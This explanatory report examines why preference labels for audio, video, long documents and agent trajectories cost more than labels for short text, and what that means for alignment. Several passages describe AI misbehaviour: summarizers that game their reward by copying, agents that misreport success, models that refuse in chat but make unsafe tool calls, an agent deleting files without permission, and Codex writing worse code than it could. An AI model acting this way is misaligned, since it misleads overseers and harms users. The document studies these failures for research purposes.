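# Uneven labeling costs across text, audio, video, long documents and AI agents, and the behaviours they leave under-aligned

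## What preference labels are and why their cost varies

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one output of an AI model is better than another, or a rating that implies such a ranking. AI developers pay people, known as raters, to make these judgments in large numbers, and then train models toward the kind of output the raters preferred. The approach suits qualities that nobody can put into a formula, such as helpfulness or tact in a refusal, because most people can still compare two answers and pick one. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

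The price of a label depends heavily on the format of the output that the rater has to judge. Most of the work involves short text, audio, video, long documents or agent trajectories. An agent trajectory is the full record of a task that an AI system carried out with software tools, including its messages, its tool calls, their results and the final state. Comparing two short answers takes a minute or two, while going through one trajectory can take an expert half an hour.

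### From a judgment to a behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. Raters read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving any summary a numerical score. In the last stage, the summarizing model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of summary more likely. This stage needs no raters to score the summaries, so a limited number of human judgments can guide training on a far larger number of outputs.

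A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects picks to scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win. If output A has the score r_A and output B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

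Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The fraction is then about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, in which case training lowers A's score and raises B's. Raters also make occasional mistakes however large the gap is, so Christiano and colleagues included a 10% chance that any given choice was random.

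The reward model stands in for the raters, but it becomes unreliable when a model is optimized too hard against it. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately did this to some models, using an early reward model. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked better, but under heavy optimization quality fell, until the summaries the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. Developers limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, justify the penalty partly as a way to keep the model in the range where the reward model is valid, which depends on the labels. A reward model trained on two-sentence summaries hasn't been tested on scoring a spoken apology or a bank transfer, so missing labels could, in principle,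 lead to bad behaviour.

### How short text became the usual case

Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare video clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds. A set of labels took between thirty minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers kept the clips short to save labeling time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By using clips instead, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

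Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, reasoning that people often express complicated values in words. They kept the outputs short. In the style tasks, the model continued a passage by 24 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and raters chose the best of four continuations so that they had to read the prompt only once for all four. Stiennon and colleagues then collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries under 48 tokens long. Even at that length, the training set took thousands of labeler hours. Stiennon and colleagues named speech synthesis and music generation as tasks that could come next, but in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) still describe preference research as centred on text and work on speech as sparse.

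### What the rater has to do

Much of the cost of labeling short text comes from the time raters spend reading the context for the outputs, such as a passage being summarized. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an OpenAI project, reports that raters took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage from a book and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Raters typically made three comparisons per passage, which cut the reading time to roughly 0.8 minutes per comparison and the total time per label from four minutes to a little over two.

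Annotators can skim two texts side by side, but they have to listen to recordings one at a time. Broukhim and colleagues measured the difference by converting written chatbot replies into speech, then giving one group the text and another the audio. Listeners had to play each reply to the end before they could replay it or move on. They averaged 136 seconds per trial, compared with 79 for readers. Some of the gap is probably because only listeners also had to rate sound quality.

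Video also plays at a fixed pace. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, locked its vote buttons for ten seconds so that raters would watch at least one full loop of each clip. Ten seconds is the minimum for very short clips, and longer clips take longer to judge.

Long documents are harder to rate than short text because fluent prose can misreport its source, and the rater will notice only by checking that source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which had annotators check summaries sentence by sentence, found that the slowest part was locating the relevant evidence in the source document. *ReportLogic* (2026) paid annotators about $28 per instance to judge the logic of long research reports against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

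Raters under this kind of load take shortcuts, and training can pass those shortcuts on to the model. Ziegler and colleagues saw this with texts far shorter than a research report. They trained summarizers on 60,000 human judgments and got what they call "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The raters preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

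To label an agent trajectory, the rater must reconstruct what happened, because the agent may report success in its closing message despite an error in, say, its ninth tool call. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) employed three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, who needed about 20 minutes per trajectory for customer-service agents and 30 for coding agents. A model had already flagged the suspected errors, so the annotators only had to confirm or reject each one, which is easier than finding them.

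Pisupati and colleagues also cite a figure of about two hours to annotate a trajectory on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks that might each take an experienced engineer an hour. *MAADBench* (2026) breaks down what appears to be the same estimate, with one annotator spending 40 minutes on a trajectory and four rounds of verification adding 20 minutes each. The two hours are therefore a team's total. They also cover marking the errors in a single trajectory, whereas a preference label would require comparing two.

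### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

The conclusion that models behave worse with sound, video, documents and agents because of these numbers depends on three separate claims: labels for these cost more, developers therefore have fewer of them, and models behave worse as a result.

Comparing labeling costs requires times and wages for similar judgments made to the same reliability. A single rater's verdict is rarely reliable enough to train on, so the cost of a label depends partly on how many raters it needs. Broukhim and colleagues come close to a fair comparison because their two groups judged the same words. The dollar figures for reports and trajectories come from different tasks, pay rates and checking procedures, so they support little more than a rough ordering.

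*Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review of the field, found only six datasets that compare audio directly, four of them public. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project to build one reward model for many modalities, also reports large disparities in available data between modalities such as images and audio. But public counts are a poor measure of how much data companies hold. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

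Expensive labels can still be plentiful. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) had 40 trained annotators compare generated videos and kept 84,597 preference pairs after filtering, more than Stiennon and colleagues had for their short summaries. But every pair records a judgment of overall motion quality, such as whether a walking figure moves plausibly, so a developer could not learn from them whether the model should have made the video at all. A useful count of labels therefore separates them by behaviour as well as by format.

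The third claim, about behaviour, needs a different kind of evidence, which comes from giving the same model the same request in two formats and scoring the responses against one standard. Even a clear gap between the formats would not show the cause. The model may have been trained on less audio than text at earlier stages, or it may process audio poorly. Showing that the labels caused the gap requires an experiment that changes only the labels.

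So a high labeling cost does not prove that behaviour will be worse. A rich developer can pay it, get judgments from another model (AI feedback), or rely on transfer, where training on text improves behaviour in other formats. A smaller stock of labels may also do almost as well as a large one. When Stiennon and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000, each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, though this doesn't show what happens in a format that has no labels. The smart copiers were trained with plentiful labels on short outputs, and the researchers themselves still had doubts about their behaviour.

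### What "under-aligned" means

A model's behaviour is under-aligned in a format when it falls short of the developer's stated standard there but meets that standard in a better-trained format. The term is narrower than "misaligned", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses for any tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole.

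Testers need a standard for the model's behaviour before they start. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that if people infer misalignment from bad outcomes alone, it becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test. Harm is not a reliable sign of misalignment, because an aligned system can cause it by accident and a misaligned one can happen to avoid it. A published rule, such as one that the model will not move a customer's money without authorization, gives testers a standard to apply to both formats.

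In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) use a measure called conditioned divergence, which fits this definition almost exactly. They gave five models harmful requests as plain chat, and again with software tools available. Conditioned divergence is the percentage of the requests a model refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. If a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests in chat, and 15 of those 60 lead to an unsafe call once tools are available, its conditioned divergence is 25%. The other 40 requests are excluded, so a model that is lax in both settings doesn't get a worse score for that. Across the five models, the results ranged from 10% to 52% under ordinary prompting. The paired requests matched in intent but not in wording, since the tool versions named particular tools. The researchers did not examine what labels the models had been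 trained on, so their results are evidence about the gap described in the third claim, but not about its cause.

An agent can fail through lack of skill without being misaligned. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer, and counts an action as aligned if it is a genuine attempt at the user's goal and has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, even if it is inefficient or fails. For example, an agent that searches the wrong folder for an invoice is only unskilled, while one that finds the invoice and then deletes the folder without permission is misaligned.

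*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, offers the most usable rule for a test of skill. It treats a model as misaligned when the model gives an output the user does not want, even though it could have given the wanted one and could tell which was wanted. Codex wrote buggier code after prompts containing subtle bugs than after clean prompts, even when instructed to write correct code. For speech, the rule suggests first having the model transcribe the spoken request. If the transcript is wrong, the model misheard, and its answer is poor evidence about alignment.

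Under-alignment differs from misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. A matched-request test may use such requests, but it keeps the request the same and measures whether the response changes. A model that complies both in chat and with tools has a misuse problem in both settings but no gap between them. The paper reserves "misalignment" for harm that the system causes knowingly, in a broad sense of "knowingly". Behaviour can be called under-aligned without establishing what the model knew.

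Under-alignment will be hard to tell apart from a lack of skill. The Codex paper warns that a model may do badly on an input only because the input is unfamiliar, in which case the model was never capable of the better answer. The paper considers this unlikely to matter much for Codex, whose training data contained plenty of poor code. A developer testing a new speech or video model cannot assume the same, because a format with few labels may also be rare in the model's training data.

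## Calculating what one usable label costs

Of the three claims, the first is the easiest to check, because the cost of a label breaks down into a few quantities that a developer can measure or ask a vendor for. Rater pay is only the starting point. The price of a usable label, meaning a verdict reliable enough to train on, also covers second opinions, checking, the vendor's cut and the labels that the buyer throws away:

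$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{raters} \times \text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours per judgment} \times (1 + \text{review share}) \times \text{vendor multiple}}{\text{share accepted}} + \text{setup cost per item}$$

### The terms of the formula

"Raters" is the number of people who judge the same item independently. Each extra rater adds the full price of another judgment. According to the Amazon Web Services page *Amazon Augmented AI*, Amazon charges per object per reviewer on Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small paid tasks, and recommends several reviewers for accuracy.

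"Hours per judgment" includes reading the prompt and writing any explanation the buyer wants. Timing this work in a pilot is safer than relying on a target. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA (a union of Alphabet workers) and TechEquity (an advocacy group) surveyed 160 US data workers. More than half of those with an assigned time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work.

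The review share is the time a second person spends checking, divided by the time spent rating. A share of 10% means six minutes of checking per hour of rating. The formula uses the same pay rate for reviewers and raters, so if reviewers earn twice as much, a 10% share should be entered as 20%.

The vendor multiple is what the buyer pays divided by what the workers receive. It equals 1 for a developer that employs its own raters, but the developer then has to recruit and manage them.

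The share accepted is the fraction of delivered labels that the buyer keeps after quality checks. Because the other terms are divided by this share, a share of 95% adds about 5% to the cost, and a share of 50% doubles it. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard more of the early batches. If the buyer keeps half of each of the first two batches and 95% of each of the other four, the average share is 80%, and each usable label costs 19% more than at 95% throughout. Lambert also warns that labels go stale if the team cannot fit them into its training quickly, and guesses that developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model, which a strict calculation would also count as rejected.

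Setup cost per item includes writing the prompt and generating the outputs. For an agent, it also includes building or buying a software environment for it to work in. Setup cost also includes fixed costs, divided by the number of items. If a team spends $20,000 on writing instructions and training raters, that adds 10 cents per label for 200,000 labels, but $20 per label for 1,000.

### Two worked cases

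The two illustrative cases below differ only in pay and time. They use the same number of raters, review share, vendor multiple and share accepted, and both leave out setup costs.

| Step | Short text | Agent trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $20 | $90 |
| Time per judgment | 90 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Pay for one judgment | $0.50 | $67.50 |
| Three raters | $1.50 | $202.50 |
| Add 10% for review | $1.65 | $222.75 |
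| Multiply by 1.5 for the vendor | $2.48 | $334.13 |
| Divide by 0.95 for rejected labels | **$2.61** | **$351.71** |

The trajectory label costs 135 times as much because the pay rate is 4.5 times as high and each judgment takes 30 times as long. The remaining terms multiply the cost of a single judgment by 5.2 in both cases, so they don't change the ratio.

Time therefore adds much more to the cost here than expertise does. If $20-an-hour raters could judge trajectories as fast as experts, each label would still cost $78, or 30 times the short-text price. If $90-an-hour experts judged the short texts, each label would cost under $12. Developers could probably save more on trajectory labels by shortening the judgment, for instance by having a model flag suspicious steps first, than by hiring cheaper experts.

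The 45 minutes is an assumption. It allows time to compare two trajectories, whereas annotators for Pisupati and colleagues spent 20 to 30 minutes on each one. If the comparison takes 20 minutes, the label costs $156, and if it takes an hour, the label costs $469.

The other terms are also unlikely to be equal. Checking a verdict on a long task may mean redoing much of the work. With a 50% review share and 80% of labels accepted, the trajectory label costs about $570, or 219 times the short-text price. A developer might instead use one expert per trajectory but keep three raters for text, which lowers the trajectory cost to $117 and the ratio to 45. The ratio of 135 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

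Even so, a $500,000 contract buys about 192,000 of the short-text labels but only 1,420 of the trajectory labels. The 64,832 summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected would cost about $169,000 at the short-text price, while the same number of trajectory comparisons would cost nearly $23 million.

### What published projects paid for short text

The 90 seconds is in line with published timings, falling between those for Broukhim and colleagues' readers and OpenAI's book-summary raters. The $2.61 price is harder to compare because few projects publish what they paid.

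*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) is an exception. The project collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets to train reward models, and people verified a small part of them. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months. Each annotation took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At that pace, the project would have gathered about 80,000 to 120,000 annotations for at most about $80,000.

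Even the top of that range is barely a quarter of $2.61. Most of the difference comes from the multipliers. A single judgment in the worked case costs $0.50, which falls inside the Skywork range, but the total also covers two more raters, a reviewer, a vendor and rejected labels. Liu and colleagues used an in-house team, so they paid no vendor's margin, and some of them annotated without pay.

The Skywork team also made the judgments easier. Language models checked many responses for correctness in batches before the annotators saw them. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, and discarded a pair if the annotator could not tell which response was better. This suits a general-purpose reward model, but it makes the price a poor guide for a developer who needs labels on delicate refusals or tone, where many of the pairs would be the kind Skywork set aside.

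The project also gives a reason not to choose labels by price alone. Liu and colleagues varied how much help annotators had and measured the effect on a reward model's average benchmark score. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a model-written description of what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. A buyer who chose the quickest judgments could end up with the least useful ones. Curation mattered too. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement, while a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size.

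Liu and colleagues also give a budgeting example, but its items cost more than the budget. It divides $50,000 between 50,000 human-verified pairs at $0.50 each, 500,000 model-labeled pairs at $0.05 and several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01. The first two items cost $25,000 each, which uses up the whole budget, and three million filtered pairs would add $30,000. The $0.50 price for human verification is also based on an in-house team. At $2.61 each, the 50,000 verified pairs alone would cost about $130,000.

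Price lists for simple labeling go lower still. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, an undated page, lists the amounts a customer can offer a Mechanical Turk worker per task. Text and image classification share a scale that starts at $0.012, while drawing boxes around objects in an image ranges from $0.036 to $1.20. These amounts go to the worker, as AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* confirms. At $20 an hour, $0.012 pays for about two seconds of work, enough to tick a category but not to compare two answers. For a 90-second comparison, the step closest to that hourly rate is $0.48, or $19.20 an hour.

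Clarifai, an AI company that also sells labeling, charges $0.05 per text document, image or video frame, plus $0.05 per annotation, according to an undated price list. One label on a document therefore costs $0.10. A ten-second clip shot at 24 frames per second costs $1 if the customer has one frame labeled per second, and $24 if all 240 frames are labeled. These prices are for marking what a frame contains. They are little guide to the cost of asking which of two videos is better, because a rater has to watch each clip as a whole to compare them.

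### Advertised pay and pay received

The $90 an hour in the trajectory case matches job adverts from late 2026. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from the public job boards of AI training platforms, and on December 4, 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with stated rates. For roles open to US residents, the median was $90 for mathematics and science work and the same for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into unsafe behaviour.

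But rates differ enormously between platforms. The table shows the lowest and highest platform medians for some kinds of work, and what the trajectory label would cost at those rates if everything else stayed the same.

| Kind of work | Lowest median per hour | Highest median per hour | Trajectory label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (US-open roles) | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) | $195–$586 |
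| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | $117–$430 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | $78–$551 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | $145–$703 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | $70–$703 |

Pay differs between platforms partly because they hire in different places. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same category of work. That pay gap is almost as large as the one between the two worked cases. The categories are broad, so a $180 finance role and an $18 one may involve quite different tasks.

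Workers may earn less than the adverts offer. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Someone who earned $15 an hour for 29 hours and waited another eight without pay would average $11.76 an hour. The survey suggests that $20 is not too low for general text rating in the US, but it doesn't prove that the 2026 adverts exaggerate, because it covered different people, many of them probably in more routine work. At $15 an hour, the short-text label would cost $1.95.

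The formula leaves out unpaid waiting because the buyer doesn't pay for it. A buyer who wants to pay raters for waiting can enter a higher hourly rate.

### What the vendor keeps

The multiple of 1.5 is based on Mercor, a company that hires lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals as contractors to train and evaluate AI models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, so customers pay about $1.50 for every dollar a contractor receives. That article is a Chinese-language summary of The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a 2026 news report based on Mercor's financial documents.

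The same summary puts Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, at 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026. If contractor pay is the only direct cost, those margins imply multiples of 1.37 and 1.49. Mercor forecasts a margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. A 56% margin implies a multiple of about 2.27, which would make the labels in both worked examples about 50% more expensive even if contractor pay stayed the same.

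A second figure gives a rough check. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story from August, Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year. Mercor's revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, about 1.4 times its contractor pay. Revenue was growing quickly, so the ratio in August was probably somewhat higher.

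Other vendors may keep more. Innodata (2026), a listed data company, announced an adjusted gross margin of 49% for the second quarter of 2026, against a public target of 40%. That implies a multiple of about 2, or more if its direct costs include anything besides rater pay. A vendor could easily charge a higher multiple for scarce agent experts than for general text raters, but these margins would not show it because they are all company-wide averages.

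### Vendor sales and laboratory spending

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, or about $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. These customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor's gross revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October.

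Such annualized figures scale a recent period's sales up to a full year, so they are far higher than actual sales when a company is growing fast. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized sales were $760 million at the end of 2025. Its actual sales for that year were only about $360 million, judging by The Information's statement that sales in the first half of 2026 were 70% higher than in all of 2025. The Chinese summary misreports this as 70% year-on-year growth, which would mean that Mercor sold about $360 million in the first half of 2025 alone. A planner who used only the summary would badly underestimate how fast the market grew.

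Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has grown in the same way. The Information reported in 2026, citing two people familiar with its finances, that its AI-training revenue was running at nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January. Innodata, a much smaller company that reports its results publicly, had revenue of $92.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 58% from a year earlier.

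None of this measures spending on preference labels. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), written by Mercor's chief executive, describes a business that sells evaluations, training data and practice environments for agents. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had recreated hundreds of business applications in which agents can practise. Mercor's revenue therefore includes payments for grading, writing example answers, designing tests and building software. The published figures do not separate these payments or show how much was spent on text, audio, video or agents.

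The most widely repeated figure for China is that its six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* credits the figure to Forbes, which got it from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers labeling services in general, with no separate amount for training environments, and excludes what the laboratories spend at home. Domestic vendors may still be small. Osawa reported in September 2026, in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, that one of them had reached a $1 billion valuation on only $30 million of orders.

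The laboratories' own accounts don't show how much they spend on human data either. Epoch AI, a research organization, divides the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing, staff and other costs, with no separate figure for human data. That spending presumably falls mostly under "other", along with expenses such as rent and marketing, and for Anthropic, staff and other costs are combined into one figure.

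### Does human data cost more than compute?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that developers spent about 3.1 times as much on human data as on computing in 2024. If so, the price of labels would be one of the main limits on AI training. Their argument has two parts, and only the second uses the assumed price of $100 per item.

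The first part compares the estimated 2024 revenue of data-labeling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox with the computing cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The comparison is lopsided because the revenue covers all of the vendors' customers and products, while the computing total leaves out experiments, failed runs and unreleased models.

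Epoch AI's figures for three AI companies indicate that human data costs less than research computing as a whole, even if it costs more than a final training run. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development computing in 2025, while staff and all other costs apart from running its models for users came to $2.9 billion. Human data would have cost less than that computing even if it had accounted for the whole $2.9 billion. The same holds for the two Chinese companies. MiniMax's "other" costs were $86 million in the first nine months of 2025, against $142 million for research computing, and Z.ai's were $48 million in the first half of the year, against $183 million. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they rest on press reports of company projections, while the other two companies' figures come from stock-market filings.

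Zhu and Kang also report that data-labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the 88-fold increase largely to Mercor's rapid growth and do not expect such rates to last. But Mercor was too small to drive the total. By Sacra's estimate, its annualized revenue was $34.6 million at the end of 2024, about 4% of the $870 million that Scale AI earned that year. The 88-fold figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which a tiny company can dominate, and is a poor measure of how fast total spending grew.

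The second part of the argument compares data and computing costs for two models with published training costs. MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using about $500,000 of computing. At $100 per example, Zhu and Kang value the data at $14 million, 28 times the computing cost. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. At the same price per example, its data would cost $60,000, 167 times the computing cost. They add that even at $10 per example, the data would cost more than the computing in both cases.

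The break-even price is $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. The short-text label in the worked example falls between them at $2.61. At that price, the MiniMax data would cost $365,000, less than the computing, while the SkyRL-SQL data would cost about four times as much as its computing. The MiniMax data would cost at most $98,000 at Skywork's prices of $0.10 to $0.70, and $49 million at the price of the trajectory label in the worked example.

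The right price depends on what a person does for each example. A vendor would charge about $100 for 45 minutes of one $90-an-hour expert, without review or second opinions. That is reasonable for writing a hard problem and its solution, but far too much for picking the better of two short answers. The $100 price is also hypothetical for MiniMax, because Zhu and Kang value the examples as if people had labeled them all and do not show that MiniMax paid for this.

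The $500,000 figure is also unusually narrow. MiniMax spent 284 times as much on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, which is about ten times the hypothetical $14 million for data. Zhu and Kang's comparison is most useful to a small team that further trains an existing model on expert-written data, because it has no large research program to pay for and may well spend more on people than on computing.

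## What it takes to label audio and video

For short recordings, a speech label costs less than twice as much as a text label. People who hear two answers may prefer a different one from people who read them, and this matters more than the price gap. Video labels tend to cost more, partly because each clip needs several judgments.

### The same answers, read and heard

Broukhim and colleagues timed readers and listeners on 100 pairs of chatbot answers from PRISM, a public collection of rated conversations with language models. One neutral synthetic voice read all the spoken versions. Answer lengths varied widely, and in a quarter of the pairs one answer was at least 449 characters longer than the other.

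The researchers recruited 106 people in the US at $12 an hour and randomly assigned half to text and half to audio. Everyone read the earlier conversation as text, then received the two answers one after the other. They scored each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, and chose a winner or called a tie. Twelve people failed an attention check, which left 94 raters and eight to ten ratings per answer in each format.

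Readers spent 79 seconds on a pair and listeners spent 136 seconds, which at $12 an hour cost $0.26 and $0.45 respectively. Listeners found the task no harder than readers did. Both groups sped up as they worked, but their scores did not drift, so the researchers consider sessions of up to an hour workable.

### How many raters a speech label needs

The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or from chance. For a single rater it was 0.31 in audio and 0.24 in text, both of which count as poor. Averaging over several raters cancels some of the noise. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

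$$R_k = \frac{k \, r}{1 + (k-1) \, r}$$

Reliability is 0.58 with three listeners and 0.56 with four readers, both moderate by convention. With about nine raters, the study reports 0.81 for audio, above the usual threshold of 0.75 for good reliability, and 0.74 for text, just below it. The difference between the formats could be due to chance.

Nine ratings of a pair cost $2.37 in text and $4.08 in audio, excluding the other terms in the cost formula. That ratio of 1.7 is much smaller than the ratio of 135 in the earlier comparison between short text and agent trajectories.

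Even nine raters may not settle which answer in a pair is better. The reliability figures are for scores across all 200 answers, and raters can agree that one conversation got better answers than another but disagree about which answer is better within each. When Broukhim and colleagues randomly split the panels in half on a subset of 30 prompts, the halves picked the same winner only about 55% of the time. A developer should measure agreement on the judgment it will train on and expect close pairs to need more raters.

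### Readers and listeners pick different winners

The text and audio panels preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. This alone does not prove that the format changed people's preferences, because two halves of a panel judging the same format agreed about as rarely.

A statistical model of the individual scores gives better evidence. Moving from text to audio had no consistent effect on the gap between two answers' scores, but it shifted the gap by different amounts on different prompts, with a standard deviation of about 13 points out of 100. A model without these prompt-specific shifts fit the data clearly worse. So the format changes some preferences, though the study cannot show precisely in how many cases it changes which answer wins.

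The three largest disagreements suggest how this happens:

- **An interesting fact about fish.** One answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58. One listener complained that the longer answer "went off course".
- **Something light to watch.** One answer ended by drifting into an invented dialogue. Readers could skip it and scored the two answers almost equally. Listeners had to sit through it and gave that answer 34 points against 75.
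- **A six-month wrestling storyline.** One answer told a richer story but crowned the champion after three months and then broke off. Readers marked it down, but listeners preferred it, perhaps because it is hard to keep track of a plot's structure by ear.

A developer that trained a voice assistant on the readers' choices could end up rewarding extra facts and tolerating rambling. The two groups agreed more often when both had strong preferences. They disagreed on 68% of the prompts that depended on the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the self-contained prompts.

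Longer answers scored higher in both text and audio. The effect was about 40% larger in text, though that difference was barely statistically significant. Length may be less persuasive in audio because listeners can't skim an answer or see at a glance how long it is.

Raters scored whichever answer came second about 2.6 points higher, in both text and audio, so the bias seems to come from reading or hearing the answers in sequence. Text raters can avoid this by viewing both answers side by side, but listeners cannot. In 23% of trials, listeners chose to replay the first answer after hearing the second. Playing each answer first for half of the raters cancels the bias on average, although it makes individual raters disagree more. Broukhim and colleagues also recommend collecting a score for each answer instead of only asking which is better, because an analyst can correct scores for order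 afterwards.

Developers who treat small score gaps as ties need to set the cutoff separately for each format. When participants named a winner, the median gap between their two scores was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners. Treating every gap under 30 points as a tie would therefore discard more than half of the listeners' preferences but fewer than half of the readers'.

The study left out offensive or distressing material and any conversations about safety or refusals. It therefore provides no evidence on whether people judge a spoken refusal differently from a written one, which matters more for alignment than how they judge factual answers.

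### Assigning fewer raters to clear cases

Some pairs of answers need fewer raters than others. Broukhim and colleagues had an AI model score both answers ten times and used the gap between their average scores to predict how easily people would agree. In the fifth of prompts with the widest gap, a single person's rating matched the full panel's winner 76% of the time in audio and 78% in text, but where the gap was narrowest, one rating was no better than chance.

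The proposed rule assigns two raters to an audio pair if the AI gap exceeds 9 points, and three otherwise. For text, the threshold is 23 points. Using two raters instead of three cuts the human cost of a pair by a third, but only about a fifth of the pairs in the study qualified. The total cost for 100 audio pairs would therefore fall by only 7%, from $136 to about $127.

Even that estimate may be optimistic. The researchers drew their small samples of raters from the same panel that supplied the "correct" winner, which inflated the agreement between them. They also chose and tested the thresholds on the same prompts. A developer could try the rule in a pilot and spend the savings on extra raters for close pairs.

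### What a synthetic voice leaves out

Speech software reading a finished text leaves out much of what makes talk different from writing. Broukhim and colleagues list emotional tone, hesitation and background noise among the missing elements. Playing two recordings from start to finish also leaves out interruptions. When raters named a winner, the size of the difference between their two scores varied between text and audio. In a follow-up on 30 prompts, using the most expressive voice closed about 61% of that gap, though the estimate is uncertain.

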